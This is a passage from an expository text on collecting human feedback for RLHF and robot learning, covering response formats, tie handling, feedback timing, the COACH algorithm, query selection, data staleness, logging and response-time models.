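One objection to teaching evaluators the algorithm's rule is that they are there to say what they want. If they learn the rule first, their feedback may repeat the project's own assumptions while appearing to express their preferences.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't change the person's underlying reward function, only how the person turns it into answers. Ana's case partly supports them. She gives different answers to "Which clip had the better immediate result?" and "In which clip did the robot act more sensibly?", but both answers are truthful and her wishes stay the same. An algorithm can learn from either answer if it knows which question she answered.

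However, the experiments can't show that people's own wishes survive the training, because the researchers gave everyone the rewards in advance. Participants also didn't fully accept the rule they learned. When asked how often they agreed with it, those trained in partial return averaged 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. The log doesn't record this disagreement when someone follows the rule anyway. The reply also depends on people having a settled reward function that training could leave unchanged, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that people construct some preferences on the spot.

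How much this matters depends on the evaluator's role. In Coyne's terms, teaching annotators a rule is ordinary instruction if they extend the designers' judgement, but it narrows the decision they were recruited to make if they have authority to decide on behalf of the public. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who analyse RLHF as a form of survey design and content moderation, find that companies disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate such choices. Projects should at least publish their question and training material along with their results.

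Changing the algorithm is less intrusive. In all four experiments without random events, the control groups' answers agreed with regret more often than with partial return, by 7 to 15 points. To learn people's own wishes, a project can therefore ask a neutral question and have the algorithm assume that answers reflect regret. This takes more computation, because the algorithm must compute the best achievable total under each reward function it considers. It also assumes that evaluators can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful for novices. Training evaluators makes more sense when they are applying someone else's standard.

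### Thumbs, numbers and comparisons

The response format determines how much of a person's judgement the system records. Two buttons record only whether a clip was good or bad. A scale also records how good it was, and a comparison records only which of two clips was better.

*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compared the first two formats by showing 90 crowdworkers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and half gave it a number from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips repeated the first hundred, but the workers were not told this.

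| Format | Same answer the second time |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| 0–10, exact match | 25.2% |
| 0–10, within one point | 58.2% |
| 0–10, within two points | 77.7% |

Someone who picked numbers at random would fall within the two-point tolerance only about 40% of the time, less often than the 50% at which someone who pressed the two buttons at random would match herself. Using numbers also took almost no extra time, with whole sessions averaging 29 minutes 56 seconds, against 29 minutes 22 seconds for the buttons.

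The scale's main weakness is that people use it inconsistently. A 6 may be praise from one person and a complaint from another, and the same person's use of the scale changes over time. Between the first and second hundred clips, 27 of 45 people significantly changed their pattern of numbers, while 15 of 45 did so with the buttons.

Yu and colleagues designed the STEADY algorithm to deal with this. It splits each person's first 20 ratings at their average into a favourable and an unfavourable group. It then adds each later rating to whichever group keeps the two furthest apart, and converts the rating into a plus or a minus, weighted by its position within its group. So a 6 from a generous rater can count as mild criticism.

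The team trained a separate robot policy on each person's feedback. Policies trained with STEADY scored 4.22 points higher on average than those trained on good/bad answers, while policies trained on the raw numbers scored slightly lower. Possible scores ranged from −50 to 14. The extra detail in the numbers therefore helped only after the algorithm had adjusted for each person's habits. The researchers developed and tested STEADY on the same set of answers from one simple task, so a new task would be a stricter test.

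Comparisons avoid the problem of personal scales, because Ana doesn't need to decide what a 6 means. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) proves that a fine-grained ranking takes fewer comparisons than ratings, even if nobody makes mistakes. A comparison can separate two clips that both earn a 4. However, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that the value of a comparison depends heavily on which items it pairs.

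A good compromise is to ask which clip was better and then whether that clip was acceptable. The second answer takes little effort once Ana has watched both clips, and it lets her reject both if the robot chipped a glass each time. If one overall choice hides too much, the interface can ask about each criterion separately, so Ana could say that clip A was gentler and clip B faster. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators compared pairs of robot videos this way, and in some tasks they named the criteria themselves. Collecting several answers per pair reduced the time per label.

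### What "same", "can't tell" and "skip" preserve

When two clips seem equally good, a forced choice records a preference the evaluator doesn't have. The interface used by Knox and colleagues avoided this with two extra buttons, "same" and "can't tell". The training procedure counts "same" as half a vote for each clip, which pulls their rewards together. The researchers left "can't tell" answers out of training because they reflect the evaluator or the view rather than a judgement about the clips. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) explains that simulated teachers in the B-Pref benchmark skip a pair for a different reason, when both segments are too poor or uninformative to be worth comparing.

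*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that leaving out a tie button distorts the learned strength of preference. Suppose that out of 100 comparisons, Ana prefers A in 48 and B in 12, and sees no difference in 40. A standard extension of Bradley–Terry handles ties with an extra parameter $\theta$, which is at least 1 and increases with the number of ties:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \theta e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

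Swapping A and B gives the probability that she prefers B, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. Fitted to Ana's answers, this model gives a reward difference of 0.96. If there were no tie button and she split the 40 ties evenly between A and B, the count would be 68 to 32 and ordinary Bradley–Terry would give 0.75.

Forced answers can distort the result more when they don't split evenly. If Ana presses B whenever she sees no difference, because B is shorter, the count becomes 48 to 52 and the learned preference reverses. Language models showed a similar shift in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026). When the researchers removed the "uncertain" option, almost all of those answers moved to "yes". People may behave differently, but it isn't safe to assume that forced answers cancel out.

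The number of "can't tell" answers is also useful. In the training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the control group used the button 27 times in 500 comparisons, the regret group nine times and the partial-return group three times. A rule apparently makes hard choices easier, but it may also hide doubts that would be useful to the project. If "can't tell" is common for one camera angle, that angle probably hides something. If it is common for one evaluator, that person may need a better briefing. The log should therefore record "same", "can't tell" and "both bad" separately, even if the training procedure uses only some of them.

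### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

Coroiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters who starts the exchange, in an experiment published alongside their review of robot studies. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sorted crates by colour in a simulated workshop for up to 15 minutes, while a humanoid robot brought and removed the crates. From time to time, participants answered "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

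In the prompted group, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. In the unprompted group, participants opened it whenever they liked. Forty-eight people finished, and the researchers excluded four who had given no feedback, leaving 44.

| | Prompted | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Average number of responses | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Average share of thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |

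Prompting produced nearly twice as many responses, with no clear difference in workload. But multiplying the averages gives roughly 0.6 thumbs-down per prompted person, compared with 1.2 per unprompted person. The extra responses were nearly all approval, but a robot learning how close is too close needs negative feedback.

After the session, participants filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. In the unprompted group, people who had felt safer gave a larger share of thumbs-up. Each one-unit increase in the safety score multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9. In the prompted group, it multiplied them by about 1.07, which is practically no relationship. The difference between the groups is credible but imprecise, since the 95% interval runs from almost no difference to a very large one.

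Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that unprompted feedback was more sensitive to physical danger, but their estimates don't support this for danger to the participants themselves. They calculated that danger from how soon the robot would have collided with the participant. When it was greater in the five seconds before an answer, the prompted group gave slightly fewer thumbs-up, while the unprompted group showed no such drop. Both the prompted group's trend and the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

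The result on perceived safety may also depend less on who asked than on when the question appeared and how it was worded. The prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, when people are inclined to approve, and the memory of a close pass 30 seconds earlier might already have faded. The robots also always stopped before a collision, so the distance was in a sense always "sufficient". The researchers acknowledge both problems. Asking "Did the robot come closer to you than you liked?" would match the safety questionnaire better. A third group prompted at random moments would help separate the effect of being asked from the effect of being asked at the end of a delivery.

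The four people excluded for giving no feedback were probably in the unprompted group, since staying silent is easiest when nobody asks. If all four were, 15% of that group gave no feedback and its true average was about 4.5 responses. The exclusion also means that the link with perceived safety applies only to people who gave feedback. Some of those who gave none may have been comfortable, while others may have been too busy with the crates or unsure of the controls. A project that collects unprompted feedback should report how many people gave none and compare their questionnaire answers with everyone else's.

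The robot can also choose when to ask for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) studied robots that explore tunnels and sometimes get stuck. Frequent or badly timed requests frustrate operators, who may start to ignore them, but when requests are rare, operators lose track of what the robot is doing. Under a simple rule, the robot asks for help whenever it has moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. The team instead trained a policy to ask when the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and human help is likely to be useful. Robots with this policy made more progress per request than robots with the simple rule.

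Although route advice differs from preference feedback, Ana's app could use the same idea and ask for feedback straight after the robot touches a glass. Asking only at such moments would make the robot look worse than it is, so the app should also ask at random times and keep a feedback button available throughout. It should record what triggered each answer, because prompted and unprompted answers can't be pooled as if they were the same kind of evidence.

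### What silence means

According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), some trainers mainly reward good actions and ignore bad ones, others mainly punish, and some hardly respond at all. Silence from a trainer who mainly rewards suggests disapproval, while silence from one who mainly punishes suggests approval. A trainer's style depends partly on their experience of training pets.

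Instructions can tell teachers what their silence will mean to the algorithm. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people train an agent to play Pac-Man. They varied what they told people about silence and how the algorithm interpreted it, and both affected how useful the data was. If an algorithm treats silence as approval, teachers need to know that.

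Other systems infer what a lack of response means from what happens. When an operator ignores a request in the system by Jiang and colleagues, the training procedure checks the robot's next few moments. The request counts as unnecessary if the robot gets going again by itself, and as justified if it stays stuck. *MILE* (2025) models when and how people step in to correct a robot, so leaving the robot alone also counts as evidence. Its participants first watched three runs to learn what the robot could do, since people who don't know that may hold back for the wrong reasons.

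Suppose Ana likes 80% of the robot's cleanings. Without instructions on when to respond, she praises 10% of the cleanings she likes and complains about half of those she dislikes. If she says nothing, the probability that she liked the cleaning rises from 80% to only 88%. If she is also out on half the evenings and the app can't detect this, it rises to only 84%. Now suppose the app displays an instruction to respond only when something is wrong, and she then complains about 90% of the cleanings she dislikes. Her silence then raises the probability to 98%, but only on evenings when she was at home and looked at the shelf, so the app has to record whether she was home and looked.

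## Choosing which behaviour to ask about: the agent's policy, model and compute

Once the designers have settled the wording, buttons and timing, the app still has to choose two clips to show Ana. Three parts of the agent state affect which clips she sees and how she judges them. The robot's policy produces the clips, and she judges them against its usual performance. The reward model selects the pairs that seem most worth asking about. Computing time limits how many candidate clips the system can generate and how soon her latest answer affects the next query.

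### One step, three reactions

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50, with labels for punishments such as scolding and rewards such as treats.

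For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third round every dog took the long route, and the researchers compared the feedback on the first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, people who saw the step as an improvement praised it, and everyone else punished the same step. Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it can't explain these results, because all three groups had watched the same number of rounds.

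Reactions varied a lot within each group, and some people in the "bad" group must have punished the step, since the mean is so far below the median. Participants also heard in advance how good the dog was, so the description may have affected their feedback as much as the behaviour did. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, still cites this experiment for the claim that feedback depends on the policy. The experiment is narrow evidence for a claim about robots and chatbots, although the direction of the effect is plausible.

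### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, the algorithm that interprets feedback as an advantage, around this effect. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$ as usual. Averaging over the actions the policy might take gives $V^\pi(s)$, the value of its ordinary behaviour. The advantage is the difference:

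$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(s,a)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Suppose lifting a glass with one hand is worth 5 to Ana. In the robot's first week its policy averages 3, so the one-handed lift earns +2. Later the policy averages 6, and the same lift earns −1.

A system that stores both numbers as fixed rewards for the one-handed lift will learn their average, 0.5. Suppose a two-handed lift is worth 6, and Ana sees it only in the later period. She rates it 0 because it is no better than she has come to expect. The one-handed lift then has the higher stored reward, 0.5 to 0, so training pushes the robot back towards the worse action. Adding the policy's average to each rating would recover the true values of 5 and 6, but the system would need to know that average on Ana's scale.

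COACH avoids the problem by using each piece of feedback once, to adjust the current policy, and never storing it as a reward. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $\alpha$ for the step size and $f$ for the feedback, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the direction that makes the action more likely. Dividing by the action's probability keeps common actions from dominating the update because they come up more often. A standard result in reinforcement learning is that performance improves fastest along $\sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$, averaged over situations. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ from every $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the advantage and leaves the sum unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. Feedback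 that equals the advantage on average moves the policy in the right direction until small changes no longer help. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant of COACH under the same assumption.

As the agent adopts a good action, the action's advantage shrinks to zero, so a trainer can safely stop praising it. An algorithm that stores rewards may treat the decline in praise as a change in what the trainer wants. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure with TAMER, an older algorithm. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, TAMER assumes that people judge each action against a fixed ideal. A trainer gave a small wheeled robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both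 objects present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove off, because the single reward had lowered the stored value of staying below that of moving. With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours that the team tried, each in under two minutes. However, the trainer was one of the researchers, and the team had constructed the case in which TAMER failed.

The dog experiment only partly fits the advantage formula. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet the "alright" group punished it at least as harshly as the "good" group did. People probably compare behaviour both with what the agent usually does and with a fixed idea of the right answer.

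Shifting standards are mainly a problem for ratings, praise and thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, and less so for pairwise comparisons. If Ana compares the one-handed lift with the two-handed one, the difference is −1 in either period (2 − 3 early on, −1 − 0 later) because her standard cancels out. But comparisons still depend on the policy, since a robot that never lifts a glass produces no clips of lifting to compare.

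### Choosing queries by disagreement or information gain

A random pair often teaches the reward model nothing, because it could already predict the answer. One remedy is the 2017 system's method of asking about the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. Another is to keep a probability distribution over possible reward functions, called a belief, and choose the query expected to reduce its uncertainty most. If $w$ stands for the unknown reward weights and $I$ for the person's answer, the expected information gain is

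$$H(w) - \mathbb{E}_I\big[H(w \mid I)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The same quantity equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known, which is usually easier to compute. Suppose just two reward functions are possible and equally likely:

| Chance of choosing A under each reward function | Variance | Information gain |
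|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 73% and 27% | 0.05 | 0.16 bits |
| 95% and 5% | 0.20 | 0.71 bits |

The average prediction is 50% in every row, so a system that looked only for uncertain predictions could not distinguish between the rows. In the top row, both reward functions predict 50%, so the answer provides no evidence about which is correct.

Choosing questions by disagreement requires a prediction from every reward model for every candidate, but sharing a network between the models can reduce the computation. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that generated 16 chatbot responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. The system attached 100 small prediction networks to one large one, adding less than 5% to its size, and picked the pair with the highest variance across their predictions. When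 the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral". Choosing by information gain also requires the system to update a belief about the reward after each answer, which is practical for a handful of reward weights but much harder for a large neural network.

Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a conventional system trained on 200,000 choices about the original model's responses. They project a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. The choices also came from a simulated evaluator, a larger model using the Bradley–Terry formula, so they didn't include the effects of human fatigue or confusion.

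*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from selecting queries rather than choosing them at random. The experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and AI judges in place of people. Each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long with selection as with random choice. Selection rarely improved how often judges preferred the trained model, but it did prevent some runs from collapsing. One small model lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks with random pairs and nothing with selected ones.

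The two results are compatible because the methods select nearly opposite kinds of pairs. Oh and colleagues selected prompts on which the model's responses were uncertain, then chose the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, for which the answer is often already predictable. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs whose outcome was in doubt, and also updated their models after every 64 choices. Both studies used models with at most nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Anyone who wants to use selection should first check that it beats random pairs on their own task, taking the extra computation into account.

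### When an informative query is too hard

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically in *S-EPOA* why selecting pairs by disagreement tends to favour near-ties. If each reward model misjudges every clip by a point or so, they will all agree about a ten-point gap but split over a half-point gap. The proof assumes equal errors on all clips, but real models usually make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour, so the tendency will vary between projects. In their experiments, people's labels matched the true reward less often as the gap shrank. They also simulated an evaluator who guesses when two runs are too close, and who could distinguish only 24% to 36% of the pairs chosen by disagreement. A method that also favoured pairs of clearly different behaviours raised this to between 29% and 48%, still less than half.

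*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey et al., 2025) measured how often people cannot choose between similar clips. Five participants each judged 105 pairs of clips of a four-legged robot. They had to say which clip was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt, or press "Can't decide". They could not decide on around 60% of the pairs in which both clips were about equally close to the reference, but always could when the difference was largest. An answer took about seven seconds, so if all the queries were near-ties, each usable label would take about 17 seconds.

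DAPPER learns from the "Can't decide" answers to predict which pairs people will be able to judge. It also compares clips from separately trained policies, since successive versions of one policy tend to behave alike. In simulation, it needed about a tenth as many queries as earlier methods. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also selects pairs that are easier to tell apart, and reports better results with real human feedback.

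In principle, information gain accounts for difficulty, because an answer that would be a guess under every possible reward provides no information. But the preference model used in the calculation usually measures difficulty only by the difference in reward. Two long, tangled routes can differ greatly in reward and still be hard to compare.

### CRED: generating better questions

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates new candidate routes rather than selecting from an existing set. It samples possible reward weights from its current belief, keeps a varied subset and plans the best route for each. It then computes the information gain for every pair of routes. Each route looks purposeful because it is what a person with some plausible set of preferences would want.

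CRED also changes the environment. If every road on the map is asphalt, no comparison can reveal how someone feels about grass, so an outer search tries different terrains and keeps the one that allows the most informative pair. For Ana, it could move the glasses closer together on a simulated shelf, so that the robot has to trade speed against safety.

Tung and colleagues tested this with 25 people, who answered six queries per task about a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table and a delivery robot crossing a town. Each person also used two other methods, one that showed random movements in randomly altered surroundings and one that followed the best current estimate of the reward, with some random exploration.

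| Median result | CRED | Random movements | Current best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with intended reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with intended reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantages were all statistically significant except its accuracy advantage over random movements in the table task. In the simulated delivery task, where no person had to interpret the movements, random movements had produced slightly better rewards than CRED. A method can therefore perform better with a simulated evaluator even if people find it harder to use.

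The accuracy figures are limited because the correlation measures agreement with weights the researchers chose, rather than with participants' own preferences. The researchers told participants to avoid electronics or asphalt, then represented those instructions with exact weights, such as −2 for passing over electronics and −0.1 for fruit. CRED also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, which suits route planning better than chatbot answers.

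CRED also takes a lot of compute. Ten sampled preferences need ten planned routes and give 45 pairs to score. If the outer search tries 20 versions of the surroundings, a single query takes 200 planned routes and 900 scores. Tung and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest evaluating several environments in parallel. A project could also prepare queries overnight, but they would not reflect answers given the next morning.

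### Fifty judgements behind

If retraining takes 25 minutes and each judgement takes 30 seconds, an evaluator who keeps working will make 50 judgements before the queries reflect the new model. Even if Ana's first ten answers show that she hates rocking glasses, the app may keep asking about them for the next 40 queries.

The table compares four schedules for collecting 200 judgements from one evaluator. Its last column shows how many earlier answers the model has not yet learned from when it chooses a query.

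| Schedule | Time to finish | Waiting | Answers missing, after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep judging during 25-minute retraining | 1 h 40 min | None | 50–99 |
| Stop and retrain after every 50 | 2 h 55 min | 1 h 15 min | 0–49 |
| Stop and retrain after every 10 | 9 h 35 min | 7 h 55 min | 0–9 |
| Keep judging, with a smaller model that retrains in 5 minutes | 1 h 40 min | None | 10–19 |

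The top row reaches 99 because the new model was not trained on the 50 answers that arrived during its training, and up to 49 more arrive before the next model is ready. With ten evaluators working at once, these numbers would be ten times as high.

Making paid evaluators wait for retraining after every ten judgements is impractical. Batches of 50 are workable, especially if the model retrains during the breaks evaluators need between sessions. But the system should choose a varied batch, because the 50 pairs with the highest disagreement may all concern the same rocking glass. A smaller model keeps the queries more up to date, and a larger one can learn from the answers afterwards. However, the smaller model may never pick the pairs that would reveal its own blind spots.

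Which step is slow also matters. In the DAPPER experiments, updating the reward model took a few seconds and training a policy took 12 to 13 minutes, while ten human answers took an estimated 70 seconds. An evaluator on that schedule would spend more than 90% of the session waiting. When policy training is the slow step, the system can update the reward model immediately and use it to choose among existing clips while the next policy trains in the background.

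Shortening policy training reduces total time only up to a point. When Kadokawa and colleagues cut a conventional method's policy training to a tenth, the total time fell to about 40% of the original. When they cut it to a thirtieth, the total rose again because the method needed many more rounds of queries. DAPPER trained every policy from scratch and still finished in about half the time of the conventional method's best setting, because it needed so few rounds. These timings came from simulated answers and a single graphics card, so a project should measure its own timings before fixing the batch size.

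### Fresh data or old data

Even when the queries are up to date, most of the training data will describe earlier versions of the agent. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model with limited capacity fits the behaviour it has seen. It becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from that behaviour, even with more labels on the old behaviour.

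They give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output, instead of collecting new labels. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce each of the two responses, that comparison counts four times as much. These weights can become extreme, so they flattened them heavily. In a summarisation task judged by a separate reward model, the method won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 62.9% for standard training.

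Reweighting explains only part of the improvement. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, so that it measures distance from a more recent version of the policy. In a single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting also assumes that people would judge an old pair the same way now. This assumption is reasonable for comparisons, but the dog experiment suggests it is wrong for ratings. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses throughout training, and reports faster learning and better results on new data.

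But fresh data isn't always better. Several studies of language models compare "on-policy" data (responses from the model being trained) with "off-policy" data from elsewhere. Lambert notes that people often use "on-policy" loosely for data from the same family of models.

- *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that on-policy data helped more with maths and coding, and off-policy data with creative writing and personal recommendations. A mixture beat either alone.
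- In *InCo-DPO* (2025), responses from a much stronger model were more useful than a basic model's own, but less useful for models that had already gone through instruction tuning.
- *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) proposes two stages, with outside data more effective early in training and the model's own responses more effective later.

These results concern where the responses came from, and are little evidence of whether a person's judgement has become outdated. They do support starting with existing comparisons and using people's limited time for new ones once the agent is reasonably competent. Ana's robot needs few new labels to learn that smashing glasses is bad, but it won't learn how to choose between two careful ways of dusting from old clips of smashed glasses.

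A project can detect when its data has gone stale by drawing about one query in five at random from the current policy's behaviour and keeping some of those answers out of training. If the reward model correctly predicts 85% of the answers on 100 older held-out pairs but only 70% on 100 fresh ones, chance is unlikely to explain the drop, but the fresh pairs may simply be closer in quality and harder to judge. Retraining with some of the fresh labels and testing on the rest helps show which explanation is right. If accuracy recovers, the old data was the problem; otherwise, the fresh pairs are probably too similar to judge reliably.

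## Recording the state: logs, questionnaires, body signals and response time

A project can compare old labels with new ones only if it knows which version of the robot produced each clip. Detecting tired evaluators or a misleading camera angle requires similar background information, much of which is lost within seconds of the evaluator's answer.

### A record for one judgement

Suppose Ana's app saves the following when she compares the two clips of her shelf.

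| Field | Ana's entry | If the app doesn't save it |
|---|---|---|
| Clips and sides | Clip A on the left, clip B on the right, both video files kept | Lost if the sides were random |
| Reason for the query | Reward models disagreed about this pair | Lost unless the selection program kept its own log |
| Interface version | 3.2: front camera, contact marker on, "Which do you prefer?", five buttons | Recoverable from the release history if everyone had the same version |
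| Agent version | Policy 41 made the clips, reward model 17 chose the pair | Recoverable only if the team dated and kept each version |
| Evaluator | Code E-03, briefing version 2 | Lost if people share an account |
| Position in session | Twelfth query, seven minutes after the start | Recoverable from time stamps |
| Answer | Left | Lost |
| Timing | Clips ended at 20:14:06, button pressed at 20:14:10, no replay, app open throughout | Partly recoverable |
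| Confidence | 4 out of 5, asked after the choice | Lost |
| Tiredness | 3 out of 10 at the start | Lost |

The fields that describe Ana are the hardest to replace. She can't reliably report in March how sure she was about one query in January. If her partner sometimes uses the same tablet, their answers can't be reliably separated later unless the log records who answered.

Time stamps often allow researchers to recover response times from experiments that weren't designed to study them, as Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. But the gap between two saved answers also includes loading, playback and any breaks the person takes. The app should therefore save each event separately. It should also keep the raw times, because a later analyst may want to subtract reading time differently.

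Few public datasets contain this much. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, observe that standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses, is a partial exception. Four people judged each pair, and the dataset records their expertise, the total time they spent and whether their preference was clear or slight. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used it to test *ResponseRank*, a method for learning from response times, but the total time turned out to be a poor measure of how long people took to decide.

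### What logs, self-reports and body signals reveal

| Source | What it can reveal | Main source of error | Intrusion | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Speed, replays, pauses, order | The same pause can have several causes | None during the task | Shows work habits and possibly private preferences |
| Self-reports | Confidence, tiredness, strength of preference | People use scales differently and misjudge their own accuracy | A single tap, or a few minutes for the NASA-TLX | Usually low, but tiredness and mood can be sensitive |
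| Gaze | Which part of the clip the person looked at | Poor calibration, and looking without noticing | A camera or eye tracker | May involve filming the person's face and home |
| Brain activity | A reaction to a surprise or mistake | A weak signal mixed with blinks and movement | A sensor cap and set-up time | May reveal health information |

Logs can reveal personal information about evaluators. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research showing that people can infer someone's social preferences from decision speed alone. Researchers should store codes instead of names and tell evaluators that their timing is recorded. Some methods need the codes only briefly. ResponseRank, for example, uses them to group each person's answers, and researchers can then delete them from the training data.

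Confidence is the most useful self-report to collect with individual answers, but it is easy to confuse with strength of preference. Ana may be certain that clip A is slightly better. With another pair, she may suspect that one clip is far worse but feel unsure because the robot's arm hides the glass. The log should show whether she answered "How sure are you?" or "How much better is it?"

Stated confidence also needs checking against queries with known answers. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident even in answers that were wrong. If an evaluator says she is 90% sure on each of 40 known-answer queries but gets 28 right, her accuracy at that stated confidence is about 70%, with a standard error of seven percentage points. Training on the stated 90% would give her answers too much weight. Replacing it with her measured accuracy may fail on other topics, so the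 known-answer queries should resemble those used to collect feedback.

The app should ask about confidence after the choice, because a question beforehand would lengthen the response time. Asking on a random third of queries limits the extra work and lets the team check whether the question changes how people answer.

Gaze can help explain a choice. If Ana presses B and an eye tracker shows that she never looked at the rocking glass, her answer is weak evidence of whether she minds the risk. In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest using eye tracking to monitor attention and filter out unreliable responses, but leave this to future work. In some psychological models, evidence for an option builds up faster while the person is looking at it. However, looking at the glass doesn't prove that Ana noticed it moving.

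Brain signals could in principle provide feedback without any button. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, which change briefly after a person notices a mistake, but that change is hard to detect from a single event. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 80% of the mistakes Ana notices and raises a false alarm on 20% of the other clips. If she notices a mistake in 10 of 100 clips, there will be 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so fewer than a third of the alarms will be correct. That share falls further as the robot improves and makes fewer mistakes. An alarm also doesn't show which of two imperfect clips she would choose. For home use, a button and a confidence question are a much better starting point than a sensor cap.

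### How a pause can measure a preference

Response time is very easy to record and may show how strong a preference is. Li, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips alone don't show which products a customer dislikes more, but a customer who skips one product instantly and hesitates before skipping another probably dislikes the first more.

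The drift-diffusion model makes this idea precise. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. Evidence for clip A pushes the total up, evidence for clip B pushes it down, and random noise disturbs it throughout. Ana chooses A when the total reaches $+a$ and B when it reaches $-a$. After time $t$ the total is

$$E(t) = vt + W(t)$$

The drift $v$ is the average speed of the push and represents how much more Ana values A than B. $W(t)$ is random noise with an average of zero and a variance of $t$, which is what "unit noise" means. The boundary $a$ represents caution, since a cautious person waits for more evidence.

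Two properties of this process give its main formulas. The average of $e^{-2vE(t)}$ stays at its starting value of 1, including at the moment of decision. If $P$ is the probability of choosing A, then

$$P e^{-2av} + (1-P)e^{2av} = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}$$

The noise also averages out to zero, so the average total at the moment of decision equals $v$ times the mean decision time $\mathbb{E}[T]$. That total is either $+a$ or $-a$, which gives

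$$v\,\mathbb{E}[T] = aP - a(1-P) = a\tanh(av), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

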